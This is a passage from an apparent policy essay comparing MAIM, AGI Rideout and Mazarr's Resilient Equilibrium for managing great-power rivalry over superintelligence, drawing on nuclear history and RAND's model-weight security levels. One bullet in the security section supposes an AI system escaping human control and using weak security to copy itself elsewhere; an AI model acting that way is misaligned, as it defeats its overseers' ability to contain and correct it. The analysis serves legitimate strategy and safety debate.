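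Expensive protection can still reveal something about a state's intentions. In the earlier model, a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 and a failed one is worth −20. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, a bid is worth −8, so the threat of sabotage deters it. If burying the project reduces the saboteur's chances to 60 per cent, a bid is worth 28 before the cost of burial, so a state planning one would spend up to 28 on burial. A state that only wants to protect ordinary AI work worth 40 from a 5 per cent chance of destruction should spend no more than 2, even on perfect protection.

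This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a state reveals its plans if it protects its project heavily despite repeated warnings. However, this inference weakens as rivals become more willing to attack. If a peaceful state faces a 30 per cent chance of mistaken sabotage, as in the earlier example of a government acting on weak evidence, protection is worth up to 12 to it. A MAIM regime with many false alarms would therefore give innocent states a reason to protect their projects heavily, as guilty ones do.

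### How well laboratories should protect their models

The same disagreement arises over computer security. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, and one is not to pursue "security level 5". The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described five levels of protection. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the world's most capable intelligence services, and Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need years of work and government help to reach it.

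Delaney reasons that weaker security would let foreign governments see more of each other's projects and make their cyberattacks more effective, so they would have less need for missiles. Delaney argues that people who would rather see the United States race should instead support protecting data centres early, investing in training models across several sites, and threatening severe retaliation for sabotage.

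But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which requires good security. An obvious compromise is to aim for level 3 or 4, enough to stop criminals but not the Chinese or American intelligence services. It has several problems:

- A government that steals a model may fail to keep it safe. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, the WannaCry attack, which Britain and the United States blamed on North Korea, used one of them and disrupted British hospitals.
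- AI is making hackers more capable, so methods that only a major state can use today may soon be available to a gang.
- A laboratory cannot admit one foreign government and shut out the rest. Security weak enough for China's best hackers may also be weak enough for Russia's or North Korea's.
- An AI system that escaped human control could use the same weaknesses to copy itself elsewhere.

Developers could instead try to prevent theft while leaving sabotage possible. They could guard the model weights as well as they can but leave the power supply and cooling equipment outside exposed. A rival could then stop a project without obtaining a copy of the model, and terrorists would find it harder to steal one. This seems the best way to reconcile MAIM with nonproliferation, but it has a drawback for MAIM too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that theft could help China keep up with the United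 States, which would give China less to fear. If China could neither steal a model nor quietly corrupt a training run, it would have to either do nothing or attack power plants or buildings, which would be more dangerous steps on the escalation ladder.

### What "city avoidance" meant

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "city avoidance" for building large data centres in remote areas, which they compare to the placing of missile silos. In nuclear strategy, however, "city avoidance", or "no cities", was a targeting policy of sparing Soviet cities, which McNamara announced in Ann Arbor in 1962. He soon put more emphasis on assured destruction, partly because the Air Force was using the new policy to justify asking for more missiles.

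Most American silos were in thinly populated country, such as Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas, but sparing cities does not seem to have been the main reason. Early Minuteman missiles had a limited range and could reach more Soviet targets from the northern states. Sites far from the coast had more warning of missiles launched from submarines. The Air Force also wanted silos near its existing bases, and built them there even when the bases were next to cities. It put 54 Titan II missiles, which carried the most powerful warheads of any American missile, in rings around Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock.

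Remote silos would not have kept people safe in a nuclear war either. To destroy a silo, an attacker would explode a warhead at or near the ground, which throws up radioactive dust that the wind can carry hundreds of kilometres. In 1979 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a Soviet attack on American silos alone could kill 2 million to 20 million people.

Remoteness would do more good for data centres than it did for silos, because a conventional missile leaves no fallout. Models also do not need to be trained near the customers who will use them. Delaney adds that data centres should be separate from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that a saboteur need not black out a town to stop a training run. The advice is sensible even though the precedent is wrong, but following it also makes attacks more tempting, because a leader who would hesitate to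 bomb a suburb of Washington might be willing to bomb a building in the desert.

McNamara's policy would be a better precedent for another part of MAIM. Rivals could agree to limit any sabotage to the dangerous project and spare hospitals, public power supplies and ordinary computing. But Moscow rejected McNamara's distinction, and Beijing might see rules for sabotage as an attempt to make sabotage acceptable.

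### The case for forces that survive

Nuclear history also supports protecting valuable targets. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND warned that a surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground. Over the next decade the United States put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines so it could wait before responding to an attack. McNamara even suggested in a 1962 interview that the world might be safer once the Soviet Union also had forces that could survive an attack.

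The ABM Treaty was compatible with this policy. It left most cities exposed, but it did not stop either country from hardening silos or hiding submarines, and even allowed interceptors around one silo field. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to leave their missile factories open to sabotage, but Hendrycks and colleagues apply the treaty's idea of agreed vulnerability to AI projects, which are closer to missile factories than to cities.

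This weakens the precedent more than it weakens the argument for MAIM. Missile forces that could survive an attack reassured both sides because neither could use them without suffering retaliation. A superintelligence project that could survive an attack might reassure its owner but frighten everyone else because of what it will produce. States should therefore protect their data centres if preventive attacks are the main danger, but doing so removes a way of stopping one country's superintelligence if that is the greater threat.

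### AGI Rideout

Two of the RAND analysts who criticised MAIM in March 2025 have since proposed strategies based on protection. One of them, Karl Mueller, co-wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. The name comes from nuclear planning, where "riding out" an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AI develops, and to leave leaders as many options as possible afterwards. They do not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

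According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up work on countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses. They warn that the case for an all-out race depends on several assumptions all being true: that the United States will reach AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly and last, that rivals will not attack in the meantime, and that society will cope with the disruption. Even if five such assumptions each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only 33 per cent.

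Mueller described the protective measures in an earlier chapter, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They include intercepting attacks, hiding or disguising targets, hardening them, and having enough spare capacity, including in allied countries, that no single loss would be fatal. He also describes the drawbacks. A government has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The more a government values reaching AGI first, the more it will resent protective measures that slow its developers down. Protection also discourages attacks less when attackers risk little, because a hacker, for example, may then try even with a tiny chance of success.

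Rideout would respond to a rival close to superintelligence by keeping American AI running, developing defences against whatever the rival builds, and relying on retaliation to deter the rival from using it. This could work if new weapons arrive slowly. If each takes nine months to counter and the rival fields one a year, the United States is exposed for nine months and then relatively safe for three. If the rival fields one a month, the United States will soon face nine weapons at any time that it cannot yet counter. The anonymous review makes the same objection in general terms, that a country might ride out the transition only to find itself irrelevant at the end.

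Mueller has reasons to expect a slower pace. In September 2025, he did not think AGI would appear before the 2030s, and he expected armed forces to need more than a few years after that to absorb it. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic a year later makes his forecast of when AGI will appear less certain. But it has little bearing on how long armed forces would need to absorb AGI, since factories and armies may still take years to use what the AI invents.

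### Mazarr's mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium and presents it as a tentative idea. It has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They support the promise with openness about their policies and cooperation against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
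2. The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI projects, misuse and loss of control, including its ability to trace attacks.
3. It keeps investing in AI, and in putting AI to use, so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. It protects its AI industry by dispersing, hiding, defending and duplicating important parts, and prepares the rest of society to keep working through disruption.

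Mazarr considers the fourth element the most important. He wants both countries to be so hard to disable, and so capable of retaliating in various ways, that neither could expect to get away with an attack. He does not think promises alone would be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If it does, a country that keeps investing is never far behind, and most of the danger comes from a series of accidents, cyberattacks and terrorist plots that sabotage between great powers would not prevent. Mazarr accepts that a single decisive threshold could change governments' calculations, and that leaders might act on a belief in one even if none existed.

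| Question | MAIM | AGI Rideout | Mazarr's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should a state treat its own data centres? | Keep the largest ones exposed and remote | Harden, duplicate and disperse them | Harden, hide and disperse them |
| What should it promise its rivals? | To sabotage a bid for superintelligence | To respond to aggression | Not to attack their AI progress |
| What should it do if a rival nears superintelligence? | Demand inspections and sabotage the project in steps | Survive, develop countermeasures and deter attacks | Stay close behind and keep the means to retaliate |
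| When does it do worst? | When the rival can protect its project or retaliate | When new weapons arrive faster than countermeasures | When one country suddenly pulls far ahead |

If a rival were about to gain a permanent monopoly, Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack would be very hard to keep, and his plan, unlike MAIM, includes no way to stop the project. But if the monopoly only seemed imminent, his approach would avoid a war that MAIM might cause. Neither resilience strategy deals well with a foreign project that its own builders cannot control, although preparing society for disruption might limit the damage from smaller failures.

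### Whether a hardened race invites panic

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to such proposals by arguing that a race between secretive, heavily protected projects would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. While projects remain visible and vulnerable, a worried government can investigate and, if necessary, use limited sabotage. If it can do neither, it may assume the worst. It also has a reason to act before a rival finishes protecting its project.

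Iran's nuclear programme gives some support to this. In 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which enough of its enrichment would be underground at Fordow to survive an Israeli attack. He used this to argue for striking soon. Burying the plant therefore increased the pressure to attack, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. However, Israel waited another thirteen years, and the United States then bombed Fordow with weapons that Israel did not have.

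However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union's long-range missiles while they were still vulnerable. The first ones stood on exposed launch pads, and from the mid-1960s the Soviet Union built hundreds of hardened silos in plain view of American satellites. An attack would have risked Soviet retaliation with other weapons, and an attack on an American or Chinese data centre today would also risk retaliation. But American leaders did not believe the silos would give Moscow permanent control over the United States, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival would fear such control from a protected superintelligence project.

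Protection also doesn't require secrecy. Soviet silos were hard to destroy but easy to count, and in the ABM Treaty both governments promised not to deliberately hide what the other had to check by satellite. A country could likewise bury its data centre and admit foreign inspectors. That would remove much of the uncertainty Hendrycks and Khoja worry about, and make false alarms and panic less likely. But if the inspectors reported that a recursion had begun, their government would know about the danger and have no limited way to stop it.
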